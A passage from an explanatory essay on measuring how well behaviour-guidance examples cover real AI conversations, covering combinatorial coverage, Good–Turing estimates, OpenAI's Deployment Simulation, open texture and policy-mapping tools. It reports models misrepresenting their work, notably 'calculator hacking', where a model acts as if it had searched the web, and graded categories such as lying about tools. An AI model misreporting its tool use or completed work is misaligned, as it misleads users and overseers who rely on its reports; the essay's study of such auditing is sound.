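
Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation *i*, $e_j$ is the embedding of example *j*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This measure takes little work and needs no taxonomy. But increasing *r* can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, and even a small *r* may group messages that need opposite responses, like the two about a partner's forgotten password.

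Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* when they checked whether chatbots give consistent security advice. They compared 50 pairs of answers by hand and found that an entailment test, which checks whether one text follows from another, matched their judgment better than two embedding methods did. They chose the entailment test because it can detect contradictions. Their result suggests a better test for examples too. A model could read an example's explanation and judge whether the right response to a new conversation follows from it.

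Researchers have also used embeddings together with combinations of levels. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that coverage predicts a classifier's mistakes better after training that moves similar items closer together. For guidance, "similar" would have to mean "needs the same response", so people would first have to judge many pairs of cases.

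### Differences between two collections

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two collections with each other instead of with every possible combination. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of the combinations in one collection, *T*, that are missing from another, *S*:

$$SDCC^t(T\setminus S)=\frac{|T^t\setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

A value of 0 means that *S* contains every combination in *T*, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

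*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a collection of four animals: an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. The collection records whether each animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. A new collection might contain only an echidna, which has hair, lays eggs and lives in the woods. One of the echidna's three pairs of traits, hair and egg-laying, is missing from the four animals, so the difference is 1/3.

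The best-known application involves satellite images of aircraft in California. A model trained on images from the south did worse in the north, while one trained on images from the north did equally well in the south. This was surprising because the southern model had the larger training set, 21,151 images against 10,849, according to *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. Set difference offers an explanation, since the northern images covered 10% more of the south's pairs than the southern images covered of the north's.

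Guessing would also have got the direction right half the time, so this case alone is weak evidence. Lanus and Freeman also mention that models classified handwritten digits more accurately when the training set covered all of an image's combinations, and that adding a few images chosen by set difference improved a model more than adding the same number at random. These results concern training image classifiers, but an author could use the same idea to choose the next example.

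For guidance, *T* is the traffic and *S* is the set of examples. Suppose the traffic contains all 54 pairs and the examples lack only the excluded one, a child's account with the workplace helper. The difference is then 1/54, or about 2%. Although the difference is small, the author can use the missing pair to identify which exclusion to reconsider.

The measure counts a pair the same whether it occurs once or a thousand times. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this and report early work on counting frequencies. They also warn that unimportant features can make coverage misleading. In one test with satellite images, the hour of day affected accuracy but the camera's maximum angle didn't. An author likewise has little reason to worry about a missing pair if neither of its dimensions changes the right response.

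### Sampling and sorting conversations

All of these traffic measures need real conversations, which are private. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied how models behave after release. They used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and the researchers published only aggregate rates. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, traffic from developers' own products, and anything with an attached file.

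A sample without business accounts and developers' products would probably contain no workplace IT helpers or phone makers' support chats, so an author could measure coverage for only one of the three deployments. It may also lack the most sensitive questions, because the people who have them may opt out.

The next step is to sort the conversations into the author's categories or cells. Kim and colleagues, for example, searched 1.7 million English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, for those about digital security and privacy. Two researchers labeled 1,325 prompts by hand and agreed on 83% before discussing the rest. Then two language models labeled the full collection, and a third settled their disagreements. The models flagged 14,727 prompts.

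To check the result, the researchers labeled another 500 prompts. Of the prompts the classifier flagged, 98% were about security or privacy (its *precision*). It flagged 86% of all the prompts on those topics (its *recall*).

But precision depends on how common the category is. Kim and colleagues used keywords to find candidates for this check, so 74 of the 500 prompts, or 15%, were about security or privacy, compared with about 1% of the full collection. The published figures imply one false alarm among the other 426 prompts. At that rate, the full collection would produce about 4,000 false alarms, more than a quarter of all flagged prompts. The real number is probably lower, because harmless prompts full of security keywords are more likely to be flagged by mistake than ordinary ones. Still, an author should also check precision on a random sample of traffic.

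There is a standard correction for these errors. If the classifier flags a share *q* of the traffic, has recall *s*, and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, the true share is

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With Kim and colleagues' numbers, this gives 1.0% if there are no false alarms and 0.7% if they occur once in 426 prompts. False alarms at that rate hardly matter for a common cell, but they could make up most of the prompts counted in a rare one.

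The author also has to read what the classifier rejects. Kim and colleagues inspected 500 rejected prompts on which the first two models had disagreed, and found 48 that belonged in the collection. All 48 resembled prompts that the classifier had accepted, so it probably hadn't missed a distinct kind of question among such disagreements. This check can't find a kind of question that both models reject, so it's also worth reading some prompts that both rejected.

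A classifier can also hide unfamiliar cases by forcing them into a cell. Suppose a man wants the photographs from his late father's account. If the only choices for the account's owner are the user, a child and a partner, the classifier will pick one, and the conversation may count as covered. The classifier needs a fourth choice, "none of these", and someone has to read the conversations that end up there.

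The sampling method also affects what the results show. To learn what people asked about security, Kim and colleagues read 50 prompts from each of nine categories. This is a good way to find rare kinds of request, but it doesn't show how common each kind is in overall traffic. A third of these 450 prompts asked for general knowledge, though the share among all 14,727 could be quite different because the sample gives small categories the same weight as large ones.

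### How much the sample has missed

Even a large sample misses some cells. The *Good–Turing* estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of traffic in those cells:

$$\hat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations in the sample, and $\Phi_1$ is the number that are alone in their cells. Suppose an author sorts 10,000 conversations into the 59,049 cells formed by ten dimensions with three levels each. If 60 conversations are alone in their cells, about 60/10,000 = 0.6% of traffic lies in cells that the sample missed.

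This works because a conversation picked at random from the 10,000 is like a new conversation arriving after the other 9,999. It has a 0.6% chance of being alone in its cell, which means none of the others fell there, so about 0.6% of new conversations should land in an unseen cell. The estimate is slightly too high on average because 9,999 conversations cover slightly less than 10,000 do.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the same formula to decide whether software is ready for release. If each report is one user's encounter with a bug, the share of reports about bugs that nobody else has reported estimates the share of users who will meet an undiscovered bug. This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged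 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. An author who needs a reliable upper limit has to add a margin to the estimate.

They also point out that the data must record every encounter. A list with one entry per bug would make it look as if each bug had been encountered only once, and the estimate would be 100%. The same problem arises if an author deletes near-duplicate conversations before counting.

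Estimates from small samples are especially unreliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe 15 answers from a language model that fall into six groups by meaning, three of which contain a single answer. The estimate is 3/15 = 20%, but one more or one fewer single-answer group would make it 27% or 13%. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when most observations are unique. Here it changes 20% only to 20.4%, so a larger sample would help much more. If 60 conversations were unique, chance would typically change that count by about eight.

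Classifier errors may be a bigger problem than chance. If the classifier puts 1% of 10,000 conversations in the wrong cell, that's 100 mistakes, and many could land in cells that would otherwise be empty. The author should spend the hour or two it would take to read the 60 conversations before trusting the 0.6%. That figure also depends on how many cells the grid has. With only the 81 cells of the locked account, a sample of 10,000 would probably leave few or no cells unseen.

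Good–Turing concerns all unseen cells together. For one particular event that hasn't occurred in the sample, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit. If the event has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of not seeing it in *n* conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives the exact form for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 100,000 conversations, the limit is 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give the same figure in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

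The rule assumes that someone would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies which look carefully for side effects find more of them. If a classifier detects only half the cases of some behavior, finding none in 100,000 conversations puts the upper limit on the behavior's rate at 0.006% instead of 0.003%. If the classifier can't detect the behavior at all, finding none is no evidence that the behavior is rare.

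### Forecasting behavior with Deployment Simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a way to use past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. It takes a recent conversation, deletes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast and compared it with the rate after release.

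This tests models, not guidance, but it shows how well past conversations can represent future ones. The researchers compared the method with two alternatives. One was a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehavior before, which covers only disallowed content. The other was to assume that each rate would match the previous model's.

| Question | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
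| Did it predict the direction of changes of 1.5 times or more in disallowed content? | 12 of 13 (92%) | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Did it predict the direction of all changes in disallowed content? | 20 of 27 | Difficult prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Was its rate for GPT-5.4 closer, over all categories? | 11 of 20 | Unchanged rates: 9 of 20 |
| Was its rate for GPT-5.4 closer, where the rate changed by 1.5 times or more? | 8 of 11 | Unchanged rates: 3 of 11 |

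The 92% and 54% scores are based on only 13 changes. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so they couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10. It still seems fair to count those misses, since prompts that never elicit an unsafe answer on extremism don't cover it.

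Averaged over all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would not change (p = 0.66). They did better where rates changed a lot, but nobody knows before release which rates those will be. The simulation can still be useful, because assuming no change never gives any warning of one.

The worst miss was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real service, and suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated through a different system from ChatGPT's. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest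 error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, the conversations represented future traffic quite well, and the main problem was reproducing the conditions in which the model answers them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

### Sample size and auditing

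Williams and colleagues argue that their method largely turns coverage into two other problems, sample size and auditing. A large enough random sample will include every reasonably common situation without anyone having to think of it in advance. The auditing method must then be sensitive enough to notice misbehavior in the sample.

This is a big advantage over a list of prompts, which can include only what somebody thought of. But finding rare events takes enormous samples. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. And no sample of past conversations, however large, includes requests that depend on a tool the company hasn't released yet.

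There is less evidence about the auditing. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran that audit afterwards, and the behavior was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that an audit would catch any new kind of misbehavior occurring at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues call the evidence on sensitivity limited.

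In an audit, deciding what counts as misbehavior is harder than noticing what happened, and the guidance is supposed to settle that question. An auditor who reads a million conversations may find a man asking for access to his late father's account, but the sample won't show whether the model should help him. An author can use traffic to find situations and see how common they are, but people still have to choose the right responses.

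### WildChat as a substitute for private conversations

Authors outside AI companies rarely have access to such traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace it. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to have their conversations released. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT.

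The forecasts were surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, which is better than guessing but not by enough to settle a close comparison.

WildChat was much weaker on agentic behavior. For six categories linked to tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Such ratios can become huge when a behavior is very rare in one of the collections, so the exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously. But a large gap makes sense because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user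 messages.

In about 3% of the sample, the user's only message was a greeting. An author who measured traffic coverage on WildChat could therefore gain about three percentage points with an example of how to answer "hello". It is safer to use WildChat to find messages people really send, and to get the frequencies from the service the guidance is for.

### Real messages and interaction

Even perfectly representative messages don't guarantee good coverage of how a conversation develops. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks. Two trained coders scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of interaction, such as clarifying a vague request, remembering earlier messages, correcting misunderstandings and helping users check an answer.

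WildBench, a benchmark made from over a million real chatbot logs, got partial credit on two aspects and zero on the other six. Its prompts include earlier turns of the conversation, but it grades a single response. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, got partial credit on four aspects. Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, got partial credit on only one. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether a response helps the user check it.

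The coders agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.87, but in the main audit their kappa was only 0.58 on whether a benchmark tests clarification. They scored what each benchmark measures, not what its prompts contain, so a zero for WildBench doesn't mean its users never had to correct a misunderstanding. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's coverage depends on how its makers build and score it, and that using real prompts isn't enough. Deployment Simulation has a similar limit, because it generates and grades one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts of how often a model misbehaves, but such forecasts are different from examples of how a model should continue a conversation.

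People who write guidance can easily make the same mistake. In one of the twelve examples, a parent asks for steps to get into a child's account, and the model should first ask how old the child is. If the writer copied the parent's message from a real conversation, readers would learn when the model should ask that question, but not what it should do if the parent replies, "Why do you need to know?"

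## Situations that no list anticipates

An author can learn from real conversations which situations the examples have missed so far, but people will keep bringing new ones. The right fix depends on what the list was missing.

Sometimes a grid lacks a level. The grid for locked accounts, for example, has no level that covers a man who wants the photographs from his late father's email account. The author can add "a relative who has died" and write an example in which the model explains how to apply to the email company and which documents to have ready.

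A missing dimension is harder to notice. Suppose a phone maker's support chat receives the message, "I'm an AI agent acting for Maria Lopez, who forgot her password. Please send me a reset link." In the most similar example, a man has forgotten his own password, and the model checks that he is the owner before sending a link. That check isn't enough here, because an agent may have all the information about Maria needed to pass it and still not have her permission. The model should send the link only to her own phone. The grid has no dimension for who is writing, because its author assumed that people write for themselves.

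In other cases, the author's concepts don't fit the situation. Suppose a couple separates. One partner opened their photo account, the other has always paid for it, and most of the pictures belong to their adult daughter. Each of the three asks the model to lock the other two out. The concept of an "owner" works well only when the same person opened the account, pays for it and filled it. The author can add a level called "shared", but that doesn't settle whose request the model should follow.

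### When a word stops fitting

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this problem in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be a case where neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

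Shapiro and Roberts quote an example from Simon Blackburn that is closer to the case of the separated couple. The word "mother" was clear until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Asking which of them is the real mother is then fruitless, because the word developed when people could assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child.

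Open texture differs from vagueness in that the author doesn't know in advance where a line will be needed. An author can reduce the vagueness of "child" by drawing a line, such as "children under 13." *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind open texture. Nobody can finish describing a real thing, so nobody can finish defining the words for it. Statements that use those words therefore can't be conclusively verified.

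Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold, where science may eventually settle the doubtful cases, but "account owner" isn't a natural kind, since companies invented accounts. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises a more practical objection, that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The model can ask who opened the photo account if it doesn't know. But when everyone agrees on who opened it, who paid and whose pictures it holds, further questions won't reveal the owner, and someone has to decide.

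Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways to do that. People can agree on whether the word applies, let it have more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A guidance author could replace "owner" with "the person who registered the account". This would settle the couple's dispute, though perhaps unfairly, and would raise a new question when an AI agent registered the account.

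### Rules and their unforeseen cases

Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, used Waismann's term for legal rules. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who wrote it had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart's argument has four steps:

1. People who write a rule can't foresee every combination of circumstances.
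2. They have weighed the rule's purpose only against the cases they did foresee.
3. In an unforeseen case, their purpose therefore doesn't yet settle the answer. Nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for children's play.
4. Someone has to choose when the case arises. A rule rigid enough to prevent this would decide cases that its writers had never considered.

Hart accepts that rules could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and people knew all the ways those features combine. The locked-account grid is a small world of that kind, but an author can fill all 81 cells and still have no answer for the man whose father has died.

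Hart thinks rules work smoothly for the great mass of ordinary cases, and the argument doesn't show that most cases are doubtful. He also thinks a rule is still a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions. For example, someone may break a promise to visit a friend to stay with a person who is dangerously ill, but other people still have to keep their promises.

Not every rule has to give way in some unforeseen case. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) argues that only some rules in some legal systems are open to new exceptions, and that nothing in the nature of rules requires them to be. A company can decide that a rule has no exceptions, as Anthropic did with its ban on help with biological weapons, and accept an occasional bad result. Hart's account suggests that firm rules are safest for acts such as killing, where very few circumstances would change people's judgment.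 By that standard, a firm rule against secretly opening another adult's account is reasonable, but one against helping relatives with accounts is not.

Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, cautions that Waismann and Hart were describing different phenomena. The difference matters for guidance because rewording may help with the separated couple, but it can't settle what a model should do about the late father's photographs if the company hasn't decided what it wants.

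### Why surprises keep coming

Engineers of automated vehicles approach the unlisted case through risk. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any equipment failure, sorts situations into four areas. Here they are with cases about accounts:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A user has forgotten her own password | A jealous man wants his partner's messages |
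| **Unknown** | A user wants the recovery steps as a poem | An AI agent asks for a reset link |

The bottom row describes these cases as they were before anyone had thought of them, since a situation is no longer unknown once someone can name it. Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can test the known hazards directly, but they have to search for the unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen complain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the industry's safety standards still emphasize identified hazards, although a car without a driver has to cope with an open world.

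How much searching helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. Koopman (2018) imagines engineers testing a car for a billion miles, during which it meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the engineers see each about ten times and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, they see only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

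The same arithmetic applies to guidance. Suppose there are *K* kinds of situation that the examples don't help with, and each has probability *p* of coming up in a conversation. After an author has read *n* conversations and written an example for every kind that appeared, the expected rate of surprises is

$$R(n)=K\,p\,(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the author reads a million conversations and finds about 100 surprises. If there are ten kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100,000 conversations, the author sees every kind several times, and *R* falls almost to zero. If there are 10,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 million conversations, nearly all the surprises are different. Writing roughly 100 examples then lowers the rate only from 100 per million conversations to 99.

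An author can tell these two worlds apart by checking whether surprises repeat. The calculation also assumes that each example fixes exactly one kind of situation. If each example, together with its explanation, helped with 50 kinds, 100 examples could remove up to half of the surprises. In a world with many rare situations, writing examples that generalize is therefore much more valuable than writing a larger number of examples.

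Some real situations are rarer than others, and nobody knows exactly how they are distributed. In his slides, Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for a pattern in which individually rare events are together too common to ignore. In his summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he says only that such a distribution could defeat the cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He has since become more confident, arguing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that after spending tens of billions of dollars, companies have realized they can't catch every rare case and now rely on remote human assistants.

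Many of these cases combine ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car could be trained on plenty of signs, poles and people without learning this difference. Adding dimensions would capture some of these combinations, but each one multiplies the number of cells.

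### Lists of risks and recorded harms

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared what experts worry about with what has gone wrong. They took developers' concerns from model cards, the documentation that accompanies models on the Hugging Face website. For researchers' concerns they used 967 risks that the MIT Risk Repository had gathered from 43 frameworks. For events they used 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. These are the shares in five of their seven categories:

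| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers worried mostly about bias and technical failures, which together make up about half of the incidents, and paid little attention to fraud, scams and other malicious use. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on what people choose to do with a model. Many conversations with an assistant are hard to anticipate for the same reason.

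The figures show misplaced emphasis, but they can't show that a category was missing, because the language model that sorted the incidents was told to put each one into one of the seven categories, with no option for "other". The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use may also be smaller than it looks, because people rather than the model had labeled the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues had the model label those risks too, it put 32 of them, about 3%, under malicious use that people had put in other categories. This difference in labeling can't explain the much lower figure for developers, because the model sorted their risks as well.

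News reports are also an imperfect standard. A deepfake scam makes a good story, but a slow loss of jobs or skills may never be reported as an "incident". Researchers who worry about socioeconomic harm could be recognizing it before it appears in the news.

The model cards also show that a list can get longer without covering more. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 52,983 had only the default template there. Some original entries were also too general to help. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which is true but gives little idea of the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Behavior examples are less likely to be this vague because they have to describe a situation.

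### Maps with blank areas

*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who write AI policies openly choose which situations to cover instead of attempting full coverage. Mapmakers make the same kind of choice, because a map that showed every centimeter of the world would go out of date at once and be useless for finding the way.

Their tool, Policy Projector, has three layers:

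- *Cases* are inputs paired with a model's outputs. They appear as dots, with similar cases close together.
- *Concepts* are named groups of cases, such as "medical advice", each with a short definition that a language model uses to find more cases.
- *Policies* are if-then rules about concepts. For example, if an answer contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the tool should suppress the endorsement and add a source.

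Dots that belong to no concept stay visible, unlike the situations missing from a written taxonomy. In an invented scenario, a policy designer notices a distant cluster of dots about disputed territories. No policy applies to it, and the nearest concepts are weapons and terrorism, so the designer creates a concept for ongoing disputes and a rule that keeps the model neutral.

Lam and colleagues tried the tool with 12 Apple employees who worked on AI safety policy. The task was to use 400 cases to write policies for a hypothetical feature that summarizes emails and text messages. The participants first spent five minutes looking for gaps in an existing taxonomy of harms, and four of them found none. With the tool, all 12 found new gaps. They wrote 24 policies and defined 31 concepts of their own. One participant realized that blocking summaries of violent messages could hide a threat from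 the person in danger, and wrote a policy to show a warning instead.

Of the 31 concepts, 25 had no counterpart, and the other six were three ideas that each came up twice. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 81% of the next concepts from similar experts would also be new. This is a strong reason to ask several people to look for gaps, and it suggests that twelve people were far from finding them all.

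The study doesn't show how much the tool itself contributed. Everyone saw the taxonomy first, nobody worked without the tool for the same length of time, and all the participants came from one company. Lam and colleagues say they can't draw reliable quantitative conclusions about outcomes.

They also tested how well the language model sorts cases into ten of the participants' concepts. It agreed with one of the researchers 85.8% of the time. It found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged belonged. For a tool that proposes cases for people to review, wrong suggestions are better than missed cases. The 99.2% is less certain than it looks because the check included most of the flagged cases but only about 5% of the rejected ones, so a single miss in that sample could represent about twenty in the whole collection.

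Policy Projector can also suggest new concepts. To test this, the team hid 8 of the 18 categories in a labeled dataset and checked whether the tool would suggest them. One run recovered 40% of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. Each run took about a minute and cost 13 cents, so running it several times makes sense. But it repeatedly missed "adult content" and "conspiracy theories and misinformation", even though both are well-known categories.

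### When to extend the taxonomy

A map shows a blank area only if the data contain cases there, and a one-in-a-million situation is at best a single dot. The dot's position depends on embeddings, which can place requests that need opposite answers side by side. People also have to interpret the concepts in the rules. Lam and colleagues point out that a rule about any "medical question" may cover more than its author intended if the author was thinking only of people who want medical advice.

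Extending the taxonomy is still better when a gap is common or serious and the author can describe it clearly. Relatives of dead users will keep writing, so "a relative who has died" is worth adding as a level. Requests from AI agents are likely to become more common, and adding a dimension for who is writing would change many answers. For the separated couple, the author would have to decide what "owner" means before any new level could help.

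Adding examples to the list becomes a poor use of time once newly found, unanticipated situations rarely recur. Each addition then helps in very few conversations and makes the document longer for everyone. At that point, it is better to show readers which areas the examples leave out and to improve the guidance on how a model should act there.

### Provisions for the unlisted case

Reasons are the most useful thing to add to examples, but they have to be the right ones. Suppose an example has the model refuse to help a man get into his partner's account without her knowledge. The explanation could be that she hasn't agreed, or that the company sends codes only to her phone. Both support the refusal, but they lead to different answers about the late father's account. The first suggests asking whether he left any instructions, while the second suggests that a son who has his father's phone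 can go ahead. An author can test an explanation by applying it to a few situations the examples don't cover.

An old dispute in legal theory supports writing down a rule's purpose. Schauer (2008) recounts it in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a surrounding area of doubt, and Lon Fuller replied that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome. On either view, a reader needs the purpose in doubtful cases, and on Fuller's view, a reader needs it in every case.

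Since even a good reason can leave the answer open, the guidance also needs a default, such as:

> If no example fits, help with whatever is safe under every plausible reading. Ask for the fact that would settle the rest. Refer anything irreversible to a person.

The model could tell each member of the couple how to download a copy of the pictures, while declining to lock anyone out. This is more useful than refusing by default, which would also turn away the grieving son.

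A default works only if the model recognizes when to use it. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge for robotaxis, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. It is therefore safer to tie the default to something visible, such as a request to delete data or to send a reset link to a new address, than to rely on the model to notice that a case is unfamiliar. The person who takes over also needs the earlier messages, enough time and the authority to act. The remote assistants Koopman describes sometimes lack these, and they also make mistakes.

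Hart describes two techniques lawmakers use when cases vary too much for detailed rules. They can set a general standard and let a body that knows the field write the details. They can also require reasonable care and leave courts to correct people afterwards. A company could likewise let the phone maker write the rules for AI agents and ask the model to take reasonable care elsewhere. Reviewers would then check a sample of the model's decisions and turn the instructive ones into examples.

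The "other" option, for conversations that fit none of the categories, can also show when the list needs work. When Rao and colleagues used a taxonomy that had neither this option nor a category for system failures, over 62% of the developers' risks ended up under "representation and toxicity". Bias and toxicity made up 44% when there was a category for failures. An unexpectedly large category can therefore be a sign that another one is missing.

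The size of "other" will vary by chance. If two months have similar traffic and *a* and *b* conversations in "other", the change deserves attention when

$$|b-a|>2\sqrt{a+b}$$

A rise from 100 to 140 passes this test, since 40 is more than 31, while a rise from 100 to 120 does not. Someone should read a sample even when the count is steady, because a new problem can replace an old one without changing the total.

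Finally, the author should decide in advance what will lead to a revision. Reasonable triggers include:

- The same unlisted situation comes up three times in a month.
- A single mistake causes serious harm.
- The company adds a tool, since new tools bring new behavior, as ChatGPT's browser did with calculator hacking.
- Two reviewers agree on all the facts of a case but not on whether a term applies.

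A revision may not work the first time. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. An author who adds the example about Maria's agent should also test the model on a different request from an agent, such as changing the phone number that receives her reset links.
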